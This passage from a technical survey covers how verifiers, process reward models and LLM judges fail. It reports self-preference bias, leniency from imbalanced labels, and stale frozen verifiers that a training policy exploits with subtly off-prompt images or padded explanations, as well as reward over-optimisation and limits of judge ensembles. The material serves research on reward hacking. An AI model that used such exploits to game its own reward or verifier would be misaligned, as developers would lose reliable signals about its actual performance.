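Only one of the three changes affects wording alone, and on that one the two studies roughly agree. Adding confident words lowered the correlation by 0.02 or less for every PRM. For Math-Shepherd the drop was 0.011, about the same as from inserting neutral filler (0.012). The results don't really conflict, because the PRMs that both studies tested are fairly insensitive to how a step is phrased, but a solution's score can depend on the number and order of its steps, especially when the score is an average.

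Qwen3-8B's solution to the alternating sum restates its progress and checks the same result several times. A PRM that averages step scores might rate such a solution more highly than a short one with the same mistake, while a PRM that uses the lowest step score would have more chances to mark a correct step as wrong. Either effect could appear when the generator changes, even if the PRM has learned nothing about style.

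### PRMs that accept too many steps

Agrawal, Chakraborty and colleagues (2026) argue in *The Hidden Bias of Process Reward Models* that a PRM trained with the standard loss on mostly correct steps learns to accept plausible steps when it is unsure about them. In PRM800K, 73.1% of steps are correct, although only 14.2% of whole solutions are, because a wrong solution usually contains many good steps before its first mistake.

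On PRMBench, Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-7B accepted 95% of correct steps but also 69% of incorrect ones. ReasonEval-7B accepted 96% of correct steps and 79% of incorrect ones. Agrawal and colleagues present accepting incorrect steps as a general failing of PRMs. In their own figures, however, GenPRM-7B, a generative verifier, accepted only 26% of incorrect steps, but it also rejected almost half of the correct ones.

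Under the signal detection model applied earlier to prompted judges, the Qwen PRM's threshold would maximise accuracy if about 78% of steps were correct. That is close to the share of correct steps in PRM800K, so an imbalance of this size could account for most of the leniency even if the PRM did not rely on style. The comparison is rough because Agrawal and colleagues report the label mix only for PRM800K, and other PRMs may have learned from different data.

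Their remedy, PRISM, trains on pairs of steps instead of single ones. Both steps in a pair follow the same partial solution, one correct and one incorrect, and the loss depends only on the difference between their scores:

$$\mathcal{L} = -\log \sigma\left(r(y^{\text{pos}}) - r(y^{\text{neg}})\right).$$

Here $r$ is the PRM's score and $\sigma$ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. Labels in PRM800K provided about 26,000 pairs. Later steps from the same solution served as additional incorrect examples, since a step that is true but arrives too early isn't a valid next step. This raised the total to about 220,000 pairs without new human labels. The design also partly guards against style cues, because both steps in a pair come from the same generator and the PRM can't use that generator's writing habits to tell them apart.

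PRISM reduced the share of incorrect steps that the Qwen PRM accepted from 69.3% to 47.1%, and the share of correct steps it accepted from 95.4% to 87.3%. Under the same signal detection model, the distance between correct and incorrect steps barely changed, from 1.18 to 1.21 standard deviations. The PRM mostly became stricter, which a developer could also achieve by raising its threshold. But Agrawal and colleagues report a better trade-off between accepting incorrect steps and rejecting correct ones across a range of thresholds, so PRISM probably brings some real improvement that the simple model doesn't capture.

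Another test used the PRMs to choose among solutions from a Qwen model, treated as familiar to the Qwen-based PRM, and from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, treated as unfamiliar. PRISM's advantage over the original PRM was larger with the Llama model. This fits the idea that overrating gets worse on unfamiliar text, but the test used only 100 problems, and the two generators also differ in how many problems they can solve and what mistakes they make.

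### Whether the author of the text matters

If verifiers respond to style, they might score the same mathematics differently depending on which model wrote it. Most direct tests of this use prompted judges. Jin and colleagues, who had found that judges of medical images favour their own wrong answers, ran a further 7,200 judgments with equal numbers of correct and incorrect answers from each generator. On average, the judges preferred their own answers more strongly when the answers were wrong. A preference for style alone should apply equally to right and wrong answers, so the judges also seem to repeat the mistakes they made when answering. However, judges that accept nearly all correct answers have little room to favour their own, which could also explain the difference.

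When correctness isn't at stake, judges can be biased for or against their own answers. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026), 20 judges compared answers of equal quality on tasks such as writing and explanation. Eight preferred their own answers, nine preferred other models' answers and three were close to neutral. Reasoning models can also favor their own answers. *Beyond the Surface* (2025) tested two built on Qwen2.5-32B, and both rated their own answers higher than reference judgments supported.

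A verifier's preference for its own answer is not a bias if that answer is better. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) therefore reruns earlier experiments with added baselines for quality. Some of these experiments use mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions, where the right answer is known.

The size of any family effect is also unsettled. *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text* (2026) finds no detectable premium for a judge's own model, and its review of earlier work describes self-preference as real but small, varied and mostly due to style. In one reviewed study, judges from four open model families never scored their own answers, but still scored answers from their own family 3.4 to 8.4 points higher. In another, Wataoka and colleagues found that judges give higher scores to text with low perplexity, meaning text they find predictable, whoever wrote it. This would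 make a judge favour its own family without recognising it. A verifier could also inherit this style cue from its underlying language model, before any training on labelled solutions.

Lu and colleagues found a link between similar solutions and wrong acceptances, but this doesn't show whether style is the cause. They measured similarity with a general-purpose model for comparing sentences, which probably reflects both wording and the method of solution. Two models that use the same method are more likely to make the same mistake.

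The rewriting experiment by Tiwari and colleagues comes closest to directly testing whether trained verifiers respond to style. GPT-4o rephrased ProcessBench solutions written by Qwen and Llama models, without changing the mathematics. The scores from both PRMs changed little, which suggests that it matters little which model worded a solution when the solutions are short and orderly. But GPT-4o kept the original steps, so the experiment doesn't test the effect of how a generator chooses, repeats and orders steps, which moved scores most in *EST-PRM*.

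## Verifiers left unchanged while the policy trains

A verifier that hardly reacts to rewording can still fail as a reward, as the two PRMs did in Tiwari and colleagues' study. GPT-4o's edits did not tend to raise the score, whereas reinforcement learning makes any score-raising change more frequent.

### Drift and selection

A frozen verifier can lose accuracy through passive drift or selection. In passive drift, the policy's outputs change for reasons unrelated to the verifier, such as fine-tuning on new data or training against a different reward. In selection, outputs become more common because the verifier scored them highly. In both cases the verifier gives any particular answer the same score as before, and only the mix of answers changes.

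The weights from importance weighting show how the two differ. Let $w = q/p$ be the new policy's probability of an answer divided by the old policy's, and let $g$ be the amount by which the verifier overrates the answer (its score minus 1 if the answer is correct, or minus 0 if it isn't). Since $w$ averages 1 under the old policy,

$$\mathbb{E}_q[g] - \mathbb{E}_p[g] = \mathrm{Cov}_p(w, g).$$

Average overrating therefore grows when training favours answers the verifier overrates. Under passive drift, nothing ties $w$ to $g$, so the covariance could be small or have either sign. Under selection, $w$ rises with the verifier's score, and overrated answers have inflated scores, so the covariance will usually be positive.

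Take the earlier verifier with a TPR of 0.90 and a TNR of 0.70, and a policy that gets 60 of 100 answers right. Suppose training makes accepted answers four times as likely relative to rejected ones or, in a separate run with an answer key, makes correct answers four times as likely relative to incorrect ones:

| | Before training | After rewarding acceptance | After rewarding correctness |
|---|---|---|---|
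| Share of answers that are correct | 60% | 74% | 86% |
| TPR | 0.90 | 0.97 | 0.90 |
| TNR | 0.70 | 0.37 | 0.70 |

Rewarding correctness produces pure label shift, which leaves the TNR unchanged, whereas rewarding acceptance nearly halves it, because the wrong answers that remain after training are mostly ones the verifier accepts. The policy still improves in the second case. If training continued until the verifier accepted every answer, the TNR would be zero and 82% of the answers would be correct. So a falling TNR on the current policy doesn't by itself show that the verifier is doing harm.

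Training against a fixed verifier does harm when the verifier scores some wrong answers above the right ones. Suppose the accepted correct answers score 0.90, the accepted wrong ones 0.95 and everything else 0.20, and training multiplies each answer's probability by $e^{\eta s}$, where $s$ is the score and $\eta$ the amount of optimisation. Accuracy rises from 60% to about 77% at $\eta = 4$, then falls to 50% at $\eta = 30$ and 18% at $\eta = 60$. It falls because wrong answers the policy already gave become more frequent, not because the policy learns to write new ones.

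The earlier comparison between a policy trained against the verifier and one trained against an exact check can separate drift from selection if the frozen verifier also scores the second policy's outputs. Any accuracy the verifier loses on those outputs is due to passive drift, and any further loss on the first policy's outputs is due to selection. The two policies should be about equally far from the starting policy, since otherwise the comparison would also reflect how much each had changed.

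### Fine-tuning an image generator

*Tiny Inference-Time Scaling with Latent Verifiers* includes a test in which only passive drift could occur. The generator, SANA-Sprint, makes an image in a single step. One verifier reads the generator's internal activations partway through that step and estimates whether the image will match the prompt. The other looks at the finished image through CLIP, a separate vision model. The researchers fine-tuned the generator on a collection of attractive images and left both verifiers alone. They then used each verifier to choose among candidates, and scored the choices on GenEval, an automatic test of whether an image shows the right objects, numbers, colours and positions:

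| Fine-tuning of the generator | Verifier on activations | Verifier on finished images |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80.5 | 79.1 |
| Half an epoch | 79.1 | 77.3 |
| One epoch | 76.3 | 73.9 |

Both systems scored lower after fine-tuning, but the table doesn't show that the verifiers got worse. Training a generator to make better-looking images may make it follow prompts less closely, which would lower the score even with a perfect verifier. Before fine-tuning, a single image chosen without a verifier scored 71.6. The test doesn't include the same figure for the fine-tuned generator, which would show how much of the drop came from the generator.

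The researchers stress that the verifier on activations lost less, 4.2 points against 5.2, and conclude that the generator's activations keep their meaning during fine-tuning. This would matter because the verifier depends on those activations, which fine-tuning changes. However, both systems had a time limit of 1.1 seconds, in which the activation verifier, being faster, could choose among nine images and the other among only four. A larger pool helps more when good images are rarer, so the activation verifier's growing lead may come partly from having more candidates.

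### Over-optimised reward models

The rise and fall in the toy example is a familiar pattern from preference learning. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured it in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human judgments were too expensive to collect at every stage, so a large reward model stood in for the human and supplied the "gold" score. Smaller proxy models learned from its labels, and the researchers then optimised a policy against each frozen proxy while tracking the gold score. They measured the distance travelled as $d = \sqrt{\mathrm{KL}}$, with the KL divergence taken between the optimised policy and the initial one. Under reinforcement learning, the gold score approximately followed

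$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d),$$

where $\alpha$ and $\beta$ depend on the proxy. The gold score peaks at $d = e^{\alpha/\beta - 1}$ and then declines, while the proxy's own score goes on rising. Larger proxy models put off the decline.

That work described how much quality is lost when a policy trains against a frozen proxy, mostly as a function of distance and model size. More recent experiments have examined the outputs that exploit a verifier, whether updating the verifier helps, and which of its errors a policy will exploit.

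### A judge frozen inside the generator

Some image generators use the same network to make pictures and to understand them, so the network can judge its own work. Chen and Pan (2026), in *Self-Verifier Capture in Unified Visual Generators*, trained one such model, Scale-RAE, with reinforcement learning. The reward was how strongly the network answered "Yes" when asked whether an image matched its prompt. The judge used the network's original weights throughout in one condition and the weights being trained in another. A panel of three outside models of human preference also scored the images but played no part in training.

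In all five training runs with the frozen judge, its scores rose while the panel's fell. GenEval scores dropped by 7.6 points, and scores on DPG-Bench, a second test of prompt following, dropped by 3.0. When the judge shared the policy's weights, they dropped by 9.4 and 3.9. Before training, Chen and Pan also built 300 test cases, each with a prompt, an image that fits it and one that doesn't. The frozen judge ranked the fitting image higher 81.2% of the time at every checkpoint, because neither the judge nor the test cases had changed. The shared judge's accuracy fell to 63.0%.

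Meanwhile, the rank correlation between the frozen judge and the panel on the policy's current images fell from 0.76 to 0.18. Rerunning a standard benchmark during training would not have shown this drop, because a benchmark is also a fixed set of examples.

If a policy learns to produce only high-scoring images, the narrower range of scores can weaken their correlation with other measures even if the judge is no worse. Under a normal approximation, though, the spread of the judge's scores would have to shrink to about 16% of its original size to explain the whole fall from 0.76 to 0.18. The drop in GenEval also shows that the images got worse.

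The experiment also included a different reward, based on how well the network could clean up a noisy version of its own image. Training against that reward changed GenEval by only 0.2 to 0.3 points, even though it made the images much less varied, so reinforcement learning did not by itself damage prompt following. This is good evidence for selection, although it compares image quality and not the judge's accuracy. Running the frozen "Yes" judge on images from the policies trained against the denoising reward would measure passive drift directly.

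The exploited images looked ordinary and coherent but departed from the prompt in some detail, as when a cat that should have been facing the window faced the viewer, or a white truck became a van. Chen and Pan calculated how unlikely the images were under the initial model, and the typical image from the frozen-judge runs stayed inside the range that covers 95% of the initial model's own samples. So the policy was producing mistakes that the initial model could easily have made, rather than unusual images on which one would expect a judge to fail.

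The usual safeguard is a penalty on the policy's distance from its starting point. If the overrated outputs are typical of the starting policy, this penalty does little to discourage them in particular. Chen and Pan tried a range of penalties. Those mild enough to allow learning still left the panel's score much lower, and stronger ones mostly stopped the learning. The toy example behaves the same way, since the overrated answers were there from the beginning.

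The result also held for Show-o2, a stronger generator with a different design, which lost 3.6 points on GenEval and 2.9 on DPG-Bench with a judge that Chen and Pan froze after 250 steps. The panel is an imperfect standard, however. Rewarding Scale-RAE directly for the panel's score on every image raised that score greatly but raised GenEval only from 49.5 to 51.5. A vision-language model that checked whether each image matched its prompt brought GenEval to 56.0, with a much smaller rise in the panel's score. Some of the lost agreement may therefore reflect visual taste more than the judge's accuracy.

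### Refreshing the judge with its own labels

An obvious response is to retrain the frozen judge periodically on the policy's current outputs. Chen and Pan tried this without outside labels. They trained the policy in five rounds of 2,000 steps. Between rounds, the judge labelled a sample of the policy's current images, trained on those labels and was frozen again.

Agreement with the panel recovered after each refresh and then decayed within the round. The median peak fell from 0.50 after the first refresh to 0.19 after the fourth. This experiment used three training runs per condition, compared with five in the main experiment, but the decline was steady.

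These refreshes supplied on-policy inputs with outdated labels. If the judge mistakes the van for a truck, it labels the van image as a match, and retraining on that label reinforces the mistake. It is less clear why agreement recovered at all. The judge may still have ranked some of the new images correctly, and training on them may have sharpened those distinctions without correcting the errors the policy was exploiting. As the policy moved further towards those errors, there would be fewer correct distinctions to sharpen.

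### A fixed PRM and one updated on every batch

With an answer key, the labels for each refresh can be right. Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2025) made the comparison for mathematics and code in *Process Reinforcement through Implicit Rewards*, usually known by the name of its method, PRIME. Their PRM is called implicit because nobody labels any steps. It consists of two language models, a trained one $\pi_\phi$ and a fixed reference $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, and the reward for token $y_t$ is

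$$r_t = \beta \log \frac{\pi_\phi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})},$$

where $x$ is the problem, $y_{<t}$ the solution so far and $\beta$ a scaling constant. A token earns a positive reward if the trained model finds it more probable than the reference does. Adding the rewards over a solution gives a score for the whole, and the logistic function turns that into a probability that the solution is correct. Training compares this probability with the solution's actual label by the usual log loss. Whole-solution labels are all it needs, and the token rewards come out as a by-product.

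For example, suppose $\beta$ is 0.05 and the trained model gives each token of a 500-token solution 1.05 times the probability that the reference does. Each token's reward is about 0.0024, the total is 1.22, and the estimated probability that the solution is correct is 77%. If the trained model starts as a copy of the reference, every reward is initially zero and every solution has an estimated probability of 50%, so the PRM can't distinguish correct solutions from incorrect ones until it has been trained on some labelled solutions.

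In each round of PRIME, the policy writes several solutions per problem, and a program checks the final answers. The PRM takes a training step on these labelled solutions, and the policy then trains on the PRM's token rewards and the program's verdicts. Cui and colleagues compared this with a fixed PRM trained in advance on a large extra set of solutions. They paired correct and incorrect solutions from the policy and recorded how often each PRM scored the correct one higher. The fixed PRM started out more accurate than the updated ones but got steadily worse as the policy trained, while the updated ones improved.

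As in Singh and colleagues' experiment, comparing pairs rules out label shift. The fall could still be drift or selection, because the fixed PRM was judging a policy that was training against it. The updated PRM was also judging a different policy, from its own run. Scoring the updated run's solutions with the fixed PRM would help separate drift from selection, since that policy hadn't learned from the fixed PRM's scores. If the fixed PRM declined there too, most of the loss would be drift. PRIME is also a fairly easy test of a frozen PRM, because the program's verdicts were part of the reward throughout, which limits how much reward a policy can gain from wrong solutions that the PRM scores highly.

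### A verifier that chooses the labels

Li, Shan and colleagues (2026), in *Exploiting Verification-Generation Gap*, trained a model without an answer key, using a verifier to help decide which answers count as correct. The model answers each question many times. If at least 60% of the attempts agree, the most common answer becomes the label, and the question is also used to train the verifier. Between 40% and 60%, the most common answer becomes the label without any check. Below 40%, the same model acts as verifier and tests each of the five most common answers eight times by substituting it into the problem. The most common answer that passes more than half of its tests becomes the label. If none passes, the question is skipped.

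The researchers compared this method with a version that didn't update the verifier. The model was Qwen3-4B-Base, and the table shows its results on AIME25, a set of competition problems:

| | Solved on a single attempt | Solved at least once in 16 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 7.8% | 31.6% |
| Trained, verifier not updated | 9.8% | 28.8% |
| Trained, verifier updated | 18.2% | 47.0% |

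Leaving the verifier unchanged eliminated most of the gain on single attempts at AIME25. With 16 attempts, the model did slightly worse than before training. Results were also lower on the other four benchmarks, and the verifier's error rate, counting both false acceptances and false rejections, rose above 0.35. AIME25 is a small, difficult benchmark, so its exact figures deserve less weight than the agreement across benchmarks.

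Li and colleagues attribute the result to a growing mismatch, as the generator improves while the verifier stays at the level of the untrained model. This verifier is given only the problem and a proposed answer, so it can't be reacting to an unfamiliar style of solution. A truly frozen verifier would keep the same error rate on any given answer, so its overall error rate could rise only if the candidate answers became harder to judge.

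The ablation may not have kept the verifier's behaviour fixed, though. The generator and verifier share weights, so if the researchers only switched off the verifier's part of the training, the generator's part would still have changed those weights and therefore the verdicts. The rising error would then resemble what happened to Chen and Pan's shared judge more than their frozen one. The description of a verifier "locked at the level of the base model" suggests a separate frozen copy, but the experiment's label, "w/o verifier update", is consistent with either setup.

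The comparison also doesn't separate the effect of an outdated verifier from the effect of an untrained one. Qwen3-4B-Base hasn't been tuned to follow instructions, and the updated verifier learned to give its verdict in the required format as well as to judge more accurately. Training a verifier first and then freezing it would give a better estimate of the effect of staleness alone.

### Too strict or misleading

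*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi and colleagues, 2026) reports a case where an outdated verifier did no measurable harm to the policy, unlike the cases so far. The researchers trained a model with 4 billion parameters to explain the decisions of an access gate, a list of rules that allows or blocks an action by a software agent. Each situation has ten features, such as the tool in use and the user's role, and a good explanation cites all the features that determined the decision and no others. Because there are only 124,416 possible situations, a program can work out the relevant features exactly, so the researchers could train against a faulty verifier and record the true reward for every output.

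The "stale" verifier had a copy of the gate's rules with one rule missing, as if someone had updated the gate but not the verifier. It was a program, not a learned model, and it didn't fall further behind during training because the same rule was missing throughout, even as the policy's outputs changed. Leaving out a rule changed the gate's decision in 2% to 10% of situations, depending on the rule.

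The table compares it with other faulty verifiers. The selection error is the probability that a verifier prefers the worse of two explanations, which the researchers measured on prepared examples before any training. The model's true reward before reinforcement learning was 0.731, and two figures in a cell are for two training runs:

| Verifier | Selection error | Verifier's own score late in training | True reward after training |
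|---|---|---|---|
| Exact | 0 | 0.93, 0.89 | 0.838, 0.905 |
| One rule missing | 0.02–0.04 | 0.62, 0.46 | 0.875, 0.840 |
| Random errors in 15% of features | 0.14 | 0.52, 0.35 | 0.678, 0.648 |
| Ignores superfluous features | 0.21 | 1.00, 0.99 | 0.667, 0.639 |
| Checks only the decision | 0.50 | 1.00 | 0.714 |

With a rule missing, the verifier's scores fell far below the true reward, but the policy learned as much as it did from the exact verifier. Anyone watching only the verifier's scores would have thought training was going badly.

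The training algorithm uses only the difference between each answer's score and its group's average. If a verifier scores every answer to a problem 0.3 too low, the average is also 0.3 too low, and the differences don't change. A missing rule probably has much the same effect. When the outdated copy gives the wrong decision in a situation, it marks down every explanation that reports the right one, and the policy learns little or nothing from that situation. In other situations, the verifier still ranks the explanations correctly.

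Strictness alone doesn't make an outdated verifier safe, as the row for random errors shows. That verifier also scored the policy too low, but its errors varied from one explanation to the next, and true reward fell below its starting value. The verifier that ignored superfluous features was too generous, and the policy learned to exploit this by padding its explanations. One explanation cited eight features when three had determined the decision. The verifier that checked only the decision gave nearly every answer full marks, so in 137 of 150 training steps there were no score differences to learn from. A frozen verifier that gives yes-or-no verdicts would have the same problem once selection had left the policy producing only accepted answers.

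Arunkumar and colleagues summarise the damage, meaning the true reward lost relative to training with the exact verifier, as

$$\text{damage} \approx \beta_\pm\, s\, u,$$

where $s$ is the selection error, $u$ the share of training steps in which the scores within a group differ, and $\beta_\pm$ is 1.81 for verifiers that score too high and 0.77 for those that score too low. With $s = 0.2$ and $u = 0.5$, an over-generous verifier would cost 0.18 and an over-strict one 0.08. They fitted this to 13 runs on one task, and the coefficients were much smaller when they repeated the work with different software and models. Over-generous verifiers were still the more harmful kind, and a missing rule was still harmless. They also cite recent work in which random verifier errors of up to 15% did little damage, and other work in which systematic errors caused anything from slower learning to collapse,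 with the overall error rate a poor guide to which.

An outdated learned verifier is less likely than an outdated rulebook to be wrong by the same amount about every answer to a problem. A verifier that is too strict with only some correct answers can mislead the policy. Suppose the earlier verifier that rejects second thoughts judges eight solutions from a policy. Four are correct and contain second thoughts, two are correct without them, and two are wrong. If the verifier accepts only the two correct solutions without second thoughts, it makes no false acceptances, but it steers the policy away from second thoughts even though they usually led to correct answers.

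The useful measurement is the selection error among the policy's own answers to the same problem, along with whether the scores run high or low. A test before training can't be enough for a learned verifier. Chen and Pan's judge preferred the worse image in 19% of their prepared cases, close to the 21% selection error of the verifier that encouraged padding, though the comparison is rough because the two sets of examples differ. That error might have been a warning at the start, but it stayed at 19% while the judge's agreement with the panel on new images collapsed. Measuring selection error again during training requires some independent labels. With 200 pairs of one correct and one incorrect answer, freshly sampled from the current policy, a selection error of 20% has a standard error of about 3 points, precise enough to distinguish the missing rule from the verifiers that did damage.

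## Training on many generators and combining verifiers

Developers can detect when a verifier has gone wrong by collecting new labels on the current policy's answers. To get a verifier that keeps working as the generator changes, they can train on solutions from many generators, or combine several verifiers in the hope that they make different mistakes.

### Why a mixture should help

The rule of rejecting every solution that contains second thoughts has a balanced accuracy of 0.67 on the ordinary generator's solutions and 0.50, no better than guessing, on the reasoning model's. A verifier trained on balanced data from the ordinary generator alone gains 17 points over guessing by learning this rule. The gain drops to 8 points if half the data comes from the reasoning model, and to below 2 if the ordinary generator is one of ten and the rule is useless for the other nine. Checking the mathematics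 works equally well on every generator's solutions, so each added generator makes the rule less useful by comparison.

Training on many generators works less well if a solution's style reveals which model wrote it. The verifier can then keep its shortcut of rejecting solutions that contain second thoughts, but apply it only to text that resembles the ordinary generator's. Mixing generators can also create a new shortcut. The reasoning model gets 80% of answers right and the ordinary generator 60%, so if a developer pools their solutions without balancing them, the reasoning model's style becomes evidence of correctness. Taking equal numbers of correct and incorrect solutions from each generator prevents this, but balancing only the pool as a whole doesn't.

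### What theory guarantees for several sources

If a verifier's error rate on generator $i$ is $\epsilon_i$, its error rate on a blend that takes a share $\lambda_i$ of its solutions from each generator is

$$\sum_i \lambda_i \epsilon_i \;\le\; \max_i \epsilon_i.$$

A verifier that misjudges at most 15% of solutions from each of five generators will misjudge at most 15% of any blend of them.

Mansour, Mohri and Rostamizadeh (2009), in *Domain Adaptation with Multiple Sources*, studied the harder case of a separate predictor for each source. Averaging the predictors can work very badly, even if each is accurate on its own source, because its training did nothing to control its behaviour on the others. Their remedy is to weight each predictor by how likely its source is to have produced the example. For verifiers $h_i$ and generators that write solution $y$ to problem $x$ with probability $p_i(y|x)$,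 the combination is

$$h(x,y) = \sum_i \frac{\lambda_i\, p_i(y|x)}{\sum_j \lambda_j\, p_j(y|x)}\; h_i(x,y).$$

With a convex loss, such as log loss, the combined loss on the blend is at most the weighted average of the individual losses. With language models, the verifiers' weights would be so extreme that the rule would amount to identifying the author and using the matching verifier. For two generators that differ by 25 nats over a solution, as in the earlier example, the likelier author's verifier would typically outweigh the other by about 72 billion to one.

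A stronger future model may well fall outside every blend of the training generators, and neither guarantee covers that case. In an invented example, a verifier misses 10% of careless errors and 60% of subtle ones. Subtle errors make up 10% of one training generator's errors and 30% of another's, so the verifier misses 15% of the first generator's errors, 25% of the second's and something in between for any blend. If 70% of a new generator's errors are subtle, the verifier misses 45% of them all. Adding more training generators like the first two wouldn't change this.

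### Experiments that vary the number of generators

A fair test of variety keeps the number of labelled examples fixed, since otherwise the mixture might win just by being larger. Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *ReCode*, come closest. They trained reward models to judge the reasoning that precedes a program. For each coding problem, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B wrote some reasoning, an improved version and a version with deliberate flaws, and the reward model learned to prefer the better text in each pair. For the comparison, they had Llama-3.1-70B write the texts for a random half of the problems. The table shows how often a reward model with 7 billion parameters preferred the better text, in percent:

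| Test | Untrained | Two generators | One generator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning for LiveCodeBench problems | 53.8 | 55.3 | 62.6 |
| RewardBench, code | 43.9 | 81.5 | 88.6 |
| RewardBench, mathematics | 65.8 | 89.4 | 99.8 |

Training on a single source worked best on all three tests, and also did so for a 3-billion-parameter reward model. Fan and colleagues suggest that, with a fixed budget, a stronger generator provides cleaner pairs, while mixing generators adds stylistic variation that obscures the difference in quality.

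The LiveCodeBench test favours the verifier trained on a single source, because that source, Qwen2.5-Coder-32B, also wrote the test's 219 pairs. This can't explain the RewardBench results, but the experiment has no verifier trained only on Llama's texts. If those texts were poorer training material, replacing half the data with them would lower accuracy even if variety were useful. The labels also describe flaws that a model inserted on request, so the result may not hold for judging whether naturally written solutions are correct.

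Other projects use many generators without measuring what the variety contributes. *An Efficient Rubric-based Generative Verifier for Search-Augmented LLMs* (2025) trains a verifier on answers from six models, five of them from the Qwen family, and tests it on long answers from 17 other systems, including versions of Claude, Gemini and GPT. This is a demanding test of transfer, but the paper has no single-source verifier for comparison, so it can't show whether training on six models was better than training on one.

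*Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models* (2025) uses a varied pool of language models and 78 training checkpoints of a single model. The checkpoints resemble the successive versions of a policy in training. However, the reference and the positive example are two texts by one model, and the negative is a text by another. The reward model therefore learns to recognise authorship, which a verifier of correctness should ignore.

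Research on detecting AI-generated images has better-controlled tests. *Community Forensics* (2024) reports that detectors trained on 1,000 randomly chosen generators did better in every case than detectors trained on 10 popular ones. *Sequential training of GANs against GAN-classifiers* (2023) tests detectors only on generators they hadn't trained on. For a simple type of image generator, training on one was enough to detect others of the same type, but for a more advanced type the detector needed samples from several. *Towards Universal Fake Image Detectors that Generalize Across Generative Models* (2023) found that an ordinary trained classifier still did worse than the paper's own nearest-neighbour method after images from a second generator were added to its training data.

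These results suggest that the number of generators needed depends on how much they differ. But the specific numbers won't apply to verifiers, because an image detector looks for traces that generators leave behind, while a verifier has to ignore such traces and find mistakes.

None of these studies measures how much a verifier of correctness gains from training on several generators. A clean test could have eight generators solve the same problems and collect 40,000 solutions from each, half correct and half incorrect according to an answer key. Eight verifiers would each train on one generator's solutions. Another eight would each leave out a different generator and train on about 5,700 solutions from each of the other seven, or about 40,000 in total.

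The researchers would then test every verifier on every generator's answers to new problems. For each held-out generator, they would compare the verifier trained on the mixture with seven single-source verifiers that also hadn't trained on that generator, and with one that had. If the mixture-trained verifier is more accurate than the average of the seven, variety helps. If it is more accurate than the best of them, a developer couldn't have matched it by picking one good source. The held-out generators should include the newest and strongest, because holding out a middling one mostly tests whether the verifier can interpolate.

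### Choosing how much each generator counts

A developer with several sources also has to decide how to weight them. Equal weights are simplest, but they can also be learned during training. In their survey of process reward models (PRMs), Zheng and colleagues describe DreamPRM, which alternates between training the PRM and adjusting the weights of its training domains so that the PRM generalises across tasks involving images and text.

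Another option is to train for the worst source instead of the average. Suppose one verifier has error rates of 8%, 10% and 30% on three generators and another has 16%, 17% and 18% (invented figures). The first has the lower average, 16% against 17%, but the second is safer if the next generator resembles the third. Worst-source training chooses the verifier's parameters $\theta$ to solve

$$\min_\theta \max_i L_i(\theta) \;=\; \min_\theta \max_{\lambda} \sum_i \lambda_i L_i(\theta),$$

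where $L_i$ is the loss on generator $i$ and the $\lambda_i$ are shares that add up to 1. The two sides are equal because no blend can have a higher loss than its worst component. Worst-source training therefore protects against every blend at once, but not against a generator outside them.

Training can put more weight on the sources where the verifier does worst by multiplying each source's weight by $e^{\eta L_i}$ after every batch, where $L_i$ is the loss on source $i$ and $\eta$ is a step size, and then rescaling the weights to add up to 1. With $\eta = 1$, equal starting weights and losses of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.9, the new weights are 24%, 27% and 49%. This goes wrong if a source has a high loss because its labels are bad, for example if automatic labels mark steps as incorrect after a reasoning model has corrected its mistake. Training then concentrates on the least useful source. Comparing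 each source's loss with that of a verifier trained on that source alone would help, because it shows how much of the loss is avoidable. A large verifier can also fit all its training examples, which leaves almost no training loss on any source, so the weights should depend on loss on held-out problems.

### Combining scores, verdicts or weights

A developer who already has several verifiers can combine them without new training. Averaging their scores cancels errors that differ between verifiers. Taking the lowest score protects against a single verifier badly overrating an answer. Suppose three verifiers score a wrong answer at 0.95, 0.90 and 0.40 and a right one at 0.70, 0.65 and 0.60. The averages are 0.75 and 0.65, so averaging picks the wrong answer, while the minimum picks the right one. But the minimum also penalises a correct answer that only one verifier underrates. Gupta and Joshi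 cite evidence that answers on which verifiers disagreed were mostly incorrect, which favours caution.

Averaging weights combines several verifiers into one. The developer trains several copies of one starting model, for instance on different generators' solutions, and averages each parameter across the copies. The averaged verifier takes no more compute to run than a single copy, but the copies must share an architecture and generally a starting point, so they are likely to share errors.

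Much of the early work on ensembles concerned reward models for human preferences. *FUSE* (Lee, Ma and colleagues, 2026) cites two 2023 papers on ensembles as a defence against reward hacking, where a policy earns high scores without doing the task well. Coste and colleagues reported that ensembles help, and Eisenstein and colleagues reported that they reduce the problem but don't eliminate it.

### How many votes a panel is worth

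The benefit of combining depends on whether the verifiers make the same mistakes. Suppose $m$ verifiers have errors with the same variance $\sigma^2$ and an average pairwise correlation of $r$. The variance of their average error is $\frac{\sigma^2}{m}\left(1+(m-1)r\right)$. Independent verifiers would need to number

$$m_{\text{eff}} = \frac{m}{1+(m-1)r}$$

to have the same variance. This is the panel's number of effective votes, and it can't exceed $1/r$ no matter how many verifiers the developer adds.

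*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (Kohli, 2026) reports that a panel of nine frontier judges, including GPT-4o, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and DeepSeek-V3, carries about two effective votes, a figure Gupta and Joshi repeat. On a test of whether one sentence follows from another, with the majority view of 100 people as the right answer, the correlation between judges was 0.391 and the panel was worth 2.18 votes. On RewardBench, where judges pick the better of two replies, the correlation was 0.440 and the panel was worth 1.99 votes.

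The best single judge nearly matched the panel on one of the four datasets (71.8% against 72.0%) and beat it by 2.5 to 6.5 points on the others, but finding the best judge requires labels. Established vote-weighting methods closed at most 11% of the accuracy gap between the panel and independent judges. Most of these tasks are quite different from checking solutions, so "two votes" is only a rough guide to how many independent votes nine correctness verifiers would provide.

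Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, tested newer models on 400 RewardBench pairs:

| Panel | Judges | Average accuracy | Correlation | Effective votes | Accuracy of majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small open models | 5 | 0.66 | 0.20 | 2.77 | 0.705 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5, Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.92 | 0.56 | 1.41 | 0.933 |
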